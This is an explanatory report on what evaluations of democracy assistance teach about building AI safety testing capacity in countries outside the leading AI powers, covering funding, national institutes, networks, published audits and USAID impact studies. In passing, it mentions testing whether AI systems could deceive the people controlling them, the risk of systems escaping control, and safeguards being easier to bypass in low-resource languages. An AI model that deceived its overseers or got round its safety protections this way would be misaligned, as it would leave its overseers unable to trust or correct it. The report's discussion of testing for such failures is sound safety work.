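# Lessons from democracy assistance evaluations for international AI safety capacity building

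## What are democracy assistance and AI safety capacity building?

Democracy assistance is money, training, advice or monitoring that governments, foundations and international organisations provide to strengthen democratic institutions in another country. It pays for things like research staff for a parliament, a new voter register or a team of election monitors. Capacity building is support that leaves an organisation able to do a job by itself. Parliaments and election commissions were receiving it decades before anyone offered it to people who test AI. AI safety capacity building aims to leave a public body in another country able to measure what advanced AI systems can do, and how they fail, without outside help.

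### Who pays for democracy assistance, and what it buys

Definitions of democracy assistance vary in scope. In *Democracy Aid*, Kelemen and Knutsen (2026) count only foreign aid specifically intended to support democratisation or help sustain an existing democracy, which distinguishes it from humanitarian relief and ordinary development aid. The US Congress has used a longer list in its spending laws that includes labour rights and independent media. The European Democracy Hub's tool for tracking European spending, *Where Does European Democracy Support Funding Go?*, has twelve categories. These include parliamentary strengthening (support for a legislature's staff, committees, members and budget scrutiny), electoral assistance, and election observation, in which outside or domestic monitors watch an election and report publicly on its conduct.

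Democracy assistance has Cold War roots. In 1982 President Reagan called for a campaign for democracy in a speech to the British Parliament, and the next year Congress authorised the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private, government-funded body that makes grants to groups abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy Promotion* (2017), this arrangement let the administration keep supporting dictatorships while strengthening the movements that might succeed them. The large growth came after 1989, when Congress passed aid laws for Eastern Europe and then for the former Soviet states. *Trends in Democracy Assistance* (Seligson, Azpuru and colleagues, 2008) traced American spending from 1990 to 2005 and found that a mostly Latin American effort had become a worldwide one. Across all donors, annual spending rose from under $1 billion in the late 1980s to more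 than $10 billion about twenty-five years later, according to an essay by Thomas Carothers for the Carnegie Endowment.

The United States was long the largest funder of democracy assistance. Its 2024 budget for this work was about $3 billion, of which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the State Department handled about 90 percent and the NED the rest (Carnegie Endowment 2025). The second Trump administration then closed USAID and, according to *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* (Carothers 2026), cut American democracy aid by close to 90 percent. The NED, whose grants came to $286 million a year before the cuts, still operates because it has support from both parties in Congress. Nearly half of the organisations that answered a survey for the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) had depended on American money for at least half of their budgets.

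European funders have not filled the gap. According to *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026), France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all trimmed their democracy aid since early 2025, and the European Commission has proposed a budget from 2028 with no protected sum for democracy. The EU's current programme for human rights and democracy is worth €1.5 billion over a budget period that ends in 2027, and Sweden spends around €76 million a year on the same area, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *European Democracy Support Annual Review*. Sweden has long put an unusually large share of its aid into democracy and human rights. The UK works partly through the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a small public body that received £11.2 million in the 2024–2025 financial year.

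The organisation that pays for assistance is often not the one that delivers it. A government agency may hire a consulting firm or a non-profit, such as the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which then sends advisers to the recipient. The most prominent deliverer is the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). By its own count, it was supporting one in three of the world's parliaments in 2016 (*Fast Facts Parliamentary Development*, 2016). Between 2015 and 2025 UNDP put $1.19 billion into electoral support in more than 80 countries, and it managed over $800 million in "basket funds", which pool money from several donors for one country's election.

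Democracy assistance to parliaments mostly provides people and skills. UNDP trains members and permanent staff to scrutinise bills, and supplies tools for handling budget data and opening proceedings to the public. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy helps parliaments check how governments spend public money and what effects laws have once they are in force. Election assistance involves more equipment. It usually goes to the election management body, which runs the country's elections, and covers voter registration, procurement, legal frameworks and dispute handling. Election observation is separate from this work. Early observers tended to arrive for polling day and leave soon after, but the more serious groups now keep people in the country for months, assess the whole process and work alongside domestic monitors.

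### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, whatever its official name. The UK founded the first in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out its three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments and the public. Under the same paper, the institute does not regulate, declare any system "safe" or decide whether a company may release one. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests leading systems before their public release and briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments.

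Other governments followed within months. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on advanced AI. Their work centred on testing, which fed into research, standards and international cooperation. In November 2024, ten governments and offices founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). One aim in its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) was to help a wider range of countries take part in AI safety science.

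AI testing means measuring what a system can do and how it fails. Testers may ask whether a system would help a novice with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, whether its safeguards hold up against determined attempts to bypass them, how far it manipulates its users, or whether it could deceive the people who are supposed to control it. Many tests are more modest. A recent example from Britain, the AI Security Institute's *RealityTest*, measures whether a system admits to being an AI when someone asks. Hundreds of millions of people now deal with AI systems that write and speak like humans, often on customer service lines, and fraudsters can exploit the confusion. Most earlier tests relied on typed, machine-written questions in English. *RealityTest* uses 3,152 questions gathered from about 750 people in 49 countries, in five languages and in both text and speech. Testers put these questions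 to a system and calculate the share of replies that disclose it is an AI, which they can compare across languages or between text and speech. The score covers only conversations in which the person asks, so a system could do well and still mislead people who don't.

The example also shows why a country might want its own testers. A system that behaves well in English may behave differently in a language its developers seldom check, and the developers are usually abroad. The United States and China are the leading AI powers, and their companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Public bodies elsewhere mostly test systems built abroad, and may need the developer's cooperation to get access before release. The UK is not a leading AI power but has more experience of government testing than most countries, and is relevant here mainly for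 its support of other countries. In May and June 2026, its AI Security Institute deepened its partnership with Australia's institute, issued a joint statement with Germany and released parts of its testing software for anyone to use.

### Why compare them

In both fields, outsiders try to create a body abroad whose findings may be unwelcome to powerful people. A budget committee may find that a road contract went to a minister's friends. An election commission may have to announce that the president has lost. An AI safety institute may find that a system the government has just bought from a company far larger than the institute gives dangerous medical advice. Outsiders can teach the skills this work requires, but people in the country decide whether the body can use them. The record of democracy assistance ought to be informative about those decisions because it covers many countries and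 more than three decades.

Kelemen and Knutsen argue in favour of democracy aid by listing what donors gain from it, including more trade with recipients and closer alignment in United Nations votes. A suspicious government could see the same gains as a reason for distrust. Backlash means measures that a government takes against outside support or those who receive it, such as limits on foreign funding. Ownership is the degree to which the recipient chose, leads and pays for a reform, and much of the aid literature treats a lack of it as an early sign of trouble.

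### How to tell whether support worked

The word "evaluation" causes confusion because aid officials use it for a study of whether a programme achieved its aims, while AI researchers use it for a test of an AI system. Both meanings can apply to one project, as when a donor studies the results of a programme that trained engineers to test AI systems. The terms "programme evaluation" and "AI testing" distinguish the two meanings.

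Programme evaluators distinguish outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is what a programme delivers. For example, *Strengthening democracy around the world* reports that more than 44,000 people took part in the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's 64 programmes in 2024–2025, and that the foundation engaged 4,463 parliamentarians. If some of those parliamentarians then began sending spending bills back with questions, that change in behaviour would be an outcome. If ministries wasted less money as a result, that would be impact. For an AI safety institute, the output might be twenty engineers certified in AI testing. The outcome would be that the institute tests a health ministry's chatbot before launch and the ministry acts on the result, and the impact would be that fewer patients follow bad advice.

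Outputs are easy to count, so they fill annual reports, but they can look like larger achievements than they are. UNDP aimed to enable 800 million people to take part in elections by 2025, and it reports that its support reached 911.3 million voters across 78 elections in 51 countries. This total rises whenever UNDP supports an election in a populous country, and it does not show whether the support improved any of the 78 elections.

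A good outcome during a project is not enough either, because the advisers may be doing the work. The harder standard is a durable institution, one that still does its job, with its own staff and budget, after outside support has ended. A common way to fall short is what development scholars call isomorphic mimicry, copying the form of a successful institution without its ability to do the job. A parliament's budget committee can have a meeting room and a website but never change a budget. Similarly, an AI safety institute could have a director, a logo and a seat at international meetings but never have tested a model.

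### The kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

Much of the academic work on democracy assistance uses cross-country regression. Researchers compare each country's yearly democracy score with the aid it received, and estimate how much the score tends to change with each extra dollar, holding income, past trends and other influences constant. Finkel, Pérez Liñan and Seligson (2007), in *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, did this for 165 countries. This method can mislead because donors choose where to work. Carothers describes aid organisations rushing to enter Burma and Tunisia when transitions there looked promising. Countries like that may well become more democratic without any aid, and a simple regression would wrongly attribute the change to aid. If donors instead rush to countries in crisis, the same method makes aid look harmful. Finkel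 and colleagues tried to correct for this by allowing each country its own trend and by modelling the donors' choices, but such corrections rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. A national score is also too coarse to show whether one parliament's budget office survived.

In a randomised trial, chance rather than the donor decides who receives assistance. For example, researchers can randomly assign observers to some polling stations and compare them with the stations that got none. With enough stations, the two groups should be alike in everything except the observers. Results can still mislead if the treatment affects the comparison group. If party agents move their ballot-stuffing to stations without observers, the observed stations will look cleaner than the election was. Randomisation also requires many units to assign. A country has hundreds or thousands of polling stations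 but one national parliament and one election commission, and it will probably have one AI safety institute.

In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident, rather than researchers, determines who receives aid. For example, if a donor gives extra money to every country below a certain income line, countries just under and just over the line should otherwise be similar. A later difference between them may be due to the aid, or to something else that changes at the same line, such as access to cheaper loans. Even if the aid caused the difference, the result holds only for countries near the line.

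Donor-commissioned evaluations are the most common evidence, and usually the only evidence about a particular parliament or commission. An agency has consultants or its own evaluation office read the project files and interview participants. These studies are detailed and can be frank. For example, UNDP's evaluation office reported that the agency's election advisers often worked apart from its wider governance teams. But the studies rarely have a comparison group, and interviewees may hope for another grant and consultants for another contract. Many are also done too early, when the project has just closed and its staff are still in their jobs. In the same Carnegie Endowment essay, Carothers described aid providers as deeply wary of critical outside scrutiny and too rarely willing to fund in-depth independent studies. He thought the newer enthusiasm for monitoring had not helped, because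 it often produced artificial indicators and unrealistic goals.

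## What AI safety institutions are countries outside the leading AI powers building, and who pays?

At the end of 2026, the working AI safety institutes outside the leading AI powers are nearly all in rich countries. Poorer countries more often have a draft policy, a research grant or membership in a network. Most of the money offered to them is for using AI, with comparatively little for testing it.

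### NAAIMES, the network of institutes

NAAIMES has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, India and Brazil are not members. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African country in the group, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

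Members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego where the UK also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was to build trust in AI, which the announcement linked to adoption and new jobs. Members still do much the same work, and better measurement serves safety as well as adoption, but a country that wants its institute to look for dangers now joins a network named only for measurement and science.

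The network finished its first joint guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises the guidance, which is for third-party testers, organisations that neither built the system nor use it. Under the guidance, testers first decide what they want to find out and choose benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to match. They then fix the model's settings and the scoring rules so that two teams can compare results. They also try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation, because a poorly written prompt can make a capable model look harmless. The guidance also covers running the test, keeping logs and tracing errors. Members plan to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks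 over many steps with little supervision.

Some members have also published their own shorter papers. The French institute's is probably the most useful to a small team. It advises testers short of time, staff or computing power to settle first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where these find something. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, except where publication would help an attacker, as with test questions on biological weapons.

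A new member gets methods and contacts and can take part in joint testing exercises, but it still has to find and pay its own testers.

### Kenya has a seat but no working institute

Kenya joined the International AI Safety Network without a working AI safety institute, and two years later its institute still exists only on paper. The network's founders were AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", according to the Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024), so a government could join without having an institute. Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, represented the country at the launch.

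Kenya's draft national policy on AI and emerging technologies provides for a Kenya AI Safety Institute (KAISI), which Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes as an independent technical centre. KAISI would test models, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), compare them on benchmarks and track incidents. The public had two weeks to comment, from 21 July to 4 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). The lawyers Issaias and Khaoma (2026) point out in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the draft creates no legal obligations. Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that an official still placed the draft at the validation stage in September.

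KAISI would also be one of several AI bodies. In June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI, and the draft policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council, a ministry secretariat and technical working groups. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, welcomes the Cabinet committee as a way to coordinate the other bodies, but raises the question of how the policy and a separate AI Bill will fit together. According to EY (2026), the Bill would create its own AI commissioner and advisory committee.

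Kenya is funding little of this itself. The government estimated that its 2025–2030 AI strategy would cost about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion), but the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated allocation for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots*. Foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most AI research in the country, according to the International Science Council (2026). If KAISI opened under these conditions, foreign funders would probably pay for it too.

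In September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was working with countries including Australia and the UK on a declaration about AI safety cooperation, while its own emphasis was on protecting children. The same month, Kenya signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, days after Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). A Kenyan institute that tested frontier models would have to test those of Anthropic, one of Kenya's partners.

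German aid has already supported some testing of AI systems in Kenya. Between 2022 and 2026 the auditing organisation Eticas worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, to assess thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They included a Kenyan chatbot for local weather forecasts, another that helps people find government services online, and a platform that gives farmers advice in Kenya and India. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), writing for Eticas in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe the work as light-touch assessment rather than full audit. The developers cooperated willingly, and many of the problems were cheap to fix because most systems were at an early stage. But a team that made every recommended change gained no certificate, no advantage in procurement and no better access to funding.

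### India, Brazil and South-East Asia

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and designed it so that universities and other partners do the work instead of one central laboratory. The institute is part of the national AI mission, which has a budget of about $1.25 billion. When the Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, it assigned about 20 crore rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2 percent of the total, to "safe and trusted AI". The money supports university projects on problems such as bias and deepfake detection.

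India has a shortage of AI tests. Abhishek Singh of the national AI mission said in February 2026 that the country lacked the benchmarks to measure how models perform in its 22 official languages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found only three academic audits in India, all of commercial face or speech recognition services, and all three showed performance falling sharply on Indian faces and voices. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to match people's records but could not get access to it, a problem that training more testers would not have solved.

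Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, less than half of one percent of that, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at a law university in Delhi, includes Brazil, India and Kenya in its survey of "existing and upcoming" institutes. That category covers both the UK's large institute and Kenya's proposal. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, one of the German party-linked foundations that have given democracy assistance for decades, supported the work.

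Brazil has one good example of a published audit, of Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit it and published the results. The system was designed to over-predict deaths so that it would miss fewer patients in danger, and it predicted about twice as many as occurred. But among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 68 percent of the men it flagged and only 39 percent of the women, and it also missed too many women in that age group. The auditors recommended that hospitals warn their staff about these errors. The case shows that outsiders can do this work well in a middle-income country, but it isn't evidence that Brazil has a public body able to repeat it.

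Singapore has a working AI safety institute and is the only South-East Asian member of NAAIMES. Its contribution to the network's 2026 papers covers how to test a whole AI system as people use it, rather than the underlying model. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed plans for a regional AI safety network in 2025, when Malaysia held the chair. This network could let poorer members draw on Singapore's expertise without each building an institute.

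### The African Hub and the Global South networks

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the closest Africa has to a continental AI safety centre. It is led jointly by the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. According to the think tank's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), the Hub does research, advises on policy and trains people through academic programmes and practical courses. In one of its first projects, researchers and community organisations work together to build a register of AI harms to women and girls, such as abuse with AI-generated material, and to find gaps in the policies meant to deal with them.

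Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the Hub with a multi-year grant through their joint programme, AI4D. Both countries are members of NAAIMES. The Global Center had a team of thirteen in 2025–2026, and the Hub is only one of its three large projects. The Center also works with Google and Meta on research or training. Small think tanks commonly support themselves this way, but the relationship could become awkward if the Hub began to publish tests of the companies' products. The Hub is not strictly an AI safety institute, because it belongs to a university and a think tank, and no government has assigned it to test systems.

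Two other African bodies appeared late in 2026. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini launched an AI standards centre in October, partly to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on AI rules, including on local languages and data ownership. Their standards and advice may create demand for testing, but neither body had much time to test anything in 2026.

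Civil society groups have meanwhile tried to work without national institutes. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI was launched on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its fifteen member organisations include the Global Center, IIT Madras's centre for responsible AI, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and a laboratory of Cognizant, an American technology company. *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab said at the launch that many countries were unlikely to have a safety institute in the near term. She argued that local organisations could fill part of the gap because they see problems that arise in use and that laboratory tests miss.

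Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some languages in Malawi and its region, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that translates word by word could miss an emergency.

The network announced five projects for its first year. Members planned to build multilingual benchmarks, classify gender-related harms, study testing methods with a focus on labour markets, and assess AI tools for doctors. The fifth project, on procurement, may matter most for turning test results into decisions, because a government can demand evidence that an AI system works before buying it, even if the country has no AI law. Abhishek Singh hoped the network would help hold companies to their summit commitments to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks.

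The policy institute Research ICT Africa reports in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* that 88 countries signed the summit's declaration. The accompanying voluntary schemes included a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Research ICT Africa judged the commitments thin in practice and regretted that middle powers had formed no new coalition. An Africa-Asia network of AI policymakers from seven countries, with GIZ as a partner, also met at the summit. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whose own centre had just helped to found a network, worried that so many were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Each new network needs people to attend its meetings, and small organisations have few to send.

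### Who is offering support

The United Nations has made the broadest offer, a proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help countries that lack the means to manage AI. Secretary-General António Guterres, who is calling for the fund, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

Guterres made his last large push at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. He hosted it with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Many governments are new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July had never before joined an international discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai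 Safety Framework* (2026).

In Bridgetown, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries to put these into practice. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it was not a treaty or regulation.

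The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the Call does not oblige anyone to pay.

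The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief just before the summit. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel concluded that building frontier models is only one route to AI capacity, and that some single-task applications in health or farming have already brought documented benefits. It also found that counting chips, models and trained people measures only part of a country's capacity, which also depends on data, expertise, working institutions and the ability to test and govern the systems it uses. The panel's most practical suggestion for testers is to develop test questions with native speakers. A capable university department could start this work, which costs far less than training a large model.

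In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and presented it mainly as a way to share AI technology and narrow gaps between countries. A year earlier the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. Rivalry with Washington shapes how others see these efforts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July 2026 dialogue, reflects the general view in its title. Recipients may gain from having two competing donors, as they sometimes did in the Cold War, but a testing body funded by one side may struggle to convince the other.

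The American offer of help has changed more than any other. In September 2024 the State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with large American technology companies, which together pledged more than $100 million. The partnership was meant to provide access to models and computing credits, technical training and local datasets. Testing was not among its main aims. The Biden administration left office four months later, so any country relying on the partnership lost its main sponsor. The next administration turned to exports, and an executive order of July 2025 created a programme to promote the sale of complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

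Other donors have concentrated on infrastructure and adoption. The United Arab Emirates has offered $1 billion through its AI for Development initiative to support digital infrastructure, government services and productivity in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Eyes UAE's $1 Billion Ai Initiative*. Italy works with Kenya and UNDP on research and skills under the Mattei Plan, its programme for Africa, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). A 2025 declaration by African governments announced a $60 billion continental AI fund. Testing costs far less. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new AI safety institutes at $10 million, about a hundredth of the Emirati offer.

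### The dispute over what "safety" should cover

Many people in recipient countries think the existing institutes test for the wrong things. Research ICT Africa complains that global discussions concentrate on frontier risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape control, and neglect harms its region already suffers, including targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. At the New Delhi launch, Thigo defined safety more broadly still, to include bias, misinformation and environmental damage, and wanted accountability across a system's whole life.

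Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the most detailed case that the new institutes will not close the gap in auditing. They cite records of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published across the whole Global South in ten years. They argue that the institutes' mandates cover frontier models but not systems already in use. Most poorer countries also lack the other layers of scrutiny that rich countries have, such as a market of private auditors.

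In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's system that scored 3.9 million children for risk, to help officials decide which families needed attention. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. This figure made the system look better than it was, because only about 3 in 1,000 children were ever taken from their families. At the threshold in use, the system missed roughly one in four of those children. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

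The criticism of the institutes goes a little too far. The UK institute's *RealityTest*, which checks whether systems admit to being AI, concerns ordinary users, and Singapore's paper covers testing complete systems in realistic conditions. Eticas also has an interest, since it carries out the kind of audit it wants funders to require. But its count of published audits is hard to dismiss, even if it missed a few, and an institute modelled closely on the British one probably would not have examined the child-welfare system.

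The usual argument for building this capacity is that frontier risks cross borders. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill argued that a few countries develop the models but the danger can reach any country, and that many governments can neither test a foreign model nor respond when something goes wrong. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams don't test AI, so the figures are only indirect evidence, but a country without people to handle a cyberattack is unlikely to have people who can assess whether a new model makes such attacks easier.

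Leaders of small states make the argument too. Asked at Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted governments to buy a model only if they could cut it off in an emergency.

Testing models in different languages resolves some of the disagreement. According to the UN panel's brief, people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. This concerns both frontier specialists, who see a gap in the safeguards, and Kenyan officials, who see a local harm. Native speakers in Nairobi or Accra would be better placed to find these weaknesses than a team in London, and developers would have good reason to want their results.

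Testing the child-welfare system, by contrast, required government records and a ministry willing to open them, and the public learned nothing for six years because publication was optional. A national institute that can red-team a chatbot in Swahili would still need a legal right to inspect its own government's systems and publish what it finds. Only that government can grant the right, even if foreign donors pay for the testers.

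## Does democracy assistance make countries more democratic on average?

Countries seem to have become slightly more democratic, on average, when they received more democracy assistance. The gains were smaller after 2001 than before, and some of them may reflect which countries donors chose to assist. Most of the detailed evidence is about USAID and uses national democracy scores.

### USAID's record from 1990 to 2003

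Most earlier researchers added up all foreign aid, including aid for roads and clinics, and asked whether the total promoted democracy. Finkel and colleagues instead used 38,822 USAID budget records to separate democracy spending from other aid. Yearly democracy spending rose from $128 million to $817 million (in 2000 dollars) over the period they studied.

They then gave each of the 165 countries its own starting level and its own yearly trend, and asked whether a country scored above its expected path in years when it received more assistance. In simplified form:

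democracy score = starting level + (trend × year) + (effect × assistance) + other influences + error

The other influences included economic growth, political violence, the collapse of state authority, how democratic nearby countries were, and aid from other donors. The main score came from Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates each country's political rights and civil liberties separately from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the two ratings into a 13-point scale, so one point equals a one-step change in either rating.

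An extra $10 million in democracy assistance was associated with a score 0.26 points higher, or about a quarter of a step. A full step would have taken about $38 million, while the average country received $2.3 million a year. Other American aid had no detectable effect. The researchers correctly describe $10 million as producing a sixfold increase in the change an average country could expect, but the average country gained only 0.04 points a year, so the increase is modest.

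### How the choice of recipients can create or hide an effect

Suppose ten countries differ in only one way. Five have just had a political opening and would gain 4 points on a 100-point democracy scale over the next few years without any help. The other five are stuck and would gain nothing. A donor supports five of the ten. In the first case, the assistance has no effect, but the donor prefers promising countries and picks four with an opening and one stuck country. In the second case, the assistance adds 2 points wherever it goes, but the donor prefers hard cases and picks four stuck countries and one with an opening.

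| | Donor prefers promising countries | Donor prefers hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of assistance | 0 | +2.0 |
| Average gain of recipients | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average gain of the others | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Apparent effect | +2.4 | −0.4 |

Depending on which countries receive it, useless assistance can look very effective and effective assistance can look slightly harmful. A researcher who knew which countries had opened up politically could avoid both errors by comparing countries in similar situations. But embassy staff often know things that no dataset records, such as that a general has privately agreed to retire.

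According to Finkel and colleagues, USAID gave Haiti $25–30 million more than the average country in the mid-1990s, and regularly gave Egypt $30–50 million while it scored around 3 out of 13 for democracy. USAID also reduced or closed programmes in countries that were doing well, such as Botswana and Costa Rica. Choices like these would make assistance look less effective than it was.

The country-specific trends in the model remove part of the problem, because they absorb any steady improvement already under way. The researchers also tried stricter corrections. Comparing each country only with itself, which cancels out permanent differences between countries, raised the estimate slightly, to 0.31 points per $10 million. They also used instruments, which are factors that change how much assistance a country gets but have no direct effect on its democracy. One instrument was the number of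 times the *New York Times* mentioned the US Secretary of State, or an assistant secretary, in connection with the country. More mentions went with more assistance in the next budget cycle. Using instruments lowered the estimate to 0.21, and a version that added the country's own past values as instruments gave 0.18.

The estimate stayed above zero each time, which is the study's best evidence that assistance had some effect. But the newspaper instrument is open to doubt, because a secretary of state who focuses on a country may also press its rulers to hold elections, which would link the mentions to democracy through something other than assistance. The study's tests showed no sign of this, but such tests mostly check whether the instruments agree with one another.

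### The odd result for human rights aid

Funding for elections, civil society and the media was associated with improvements in those areas, but funding for human rights was associated with a decline. Countries scored 0.75 points lower on a 100-point index of political killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment for each additional million dollars of human rights funding.

Finkel and colleagues offered three explanations for why USAID human rights funding was associated with worse human rights records. USAID may send the money to countries where a crisis has already begun, although the result persisted when they corrected for this. Better-funded human rights groups may report more abuses even if conditions have not changed. Or governments may respond to the pressure by committing more abuses. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The second would apply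 to AI safety too, since a country that starts recording AI failures will appear to have more of them.

### What survived later data

*Deepening Our Understanding of the Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2008), by the same team, extended the data by a year and found a smaller average effect. The effect shrank because Iraq received 31 percent of all USAID democracy spending in 2004 without a matching rise in its democracy score. With Iraq treated separately, the effect was 0.29 points per $10 million, close to the original figure. The human rights result remained negative after the team collected more data to explain it.

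The 2008 report is also the most informative about how long gains last. Its original model assumed that a country would fall back to its expected path within a year of losing its funding. In a version that let gains carry over, a steady $10 million a year added 0.20 points in the first year, 0.33 by the second and 0.50 by the fifth. This implies that roughly a third of the remaining gain would disappear each year after the money stopped. The model applies this average rate to every country and every kind of change, and the rate doesn't come from following institutions after donors left.

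A larger revision came with data for 2001 to 2014. The team switched to the Electoral Democracy Index produced by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects ratings from some 3,000 country experts. In *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, a study of 145 countries for USAID, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2018) found that $10 million in assistance was associated with a gain of about a third of a point on a 100-point scale. In their 2020 update, *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014*, they wrote that the effect had "decreased dramatically" from 2002.

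The 2018 report gives inconsistent figures for how far the effect fell. Its summary says that $10 million produced about 7 points in the 1990s, a figure Samantha Power repeated in *Foreign Affairs* while she was head of USAID, according to Democracy Digest. But the report's regression table gives 0.10 to 0.11 points per million dollars for the earlier period, or about 1 point per $10 million, and implies roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points per $10 million for the later period. The effect therefore seems to have fallen by about half or a little more, from a level far below 7 points. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the team had to join two sets of budget records, one of planned spending and the other of actual commitments.

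The later estimate is fragile in other ways. It could not be distinguished from zero when Finkel and colleagues measured assistance per person or as a share of the economy. None of their corrections for how recipients were chosen passed every statistical test. One set of instrumental variables gave an effect several times larger than the main estimate, but they rejected it because those variables were only weakly related to spending.

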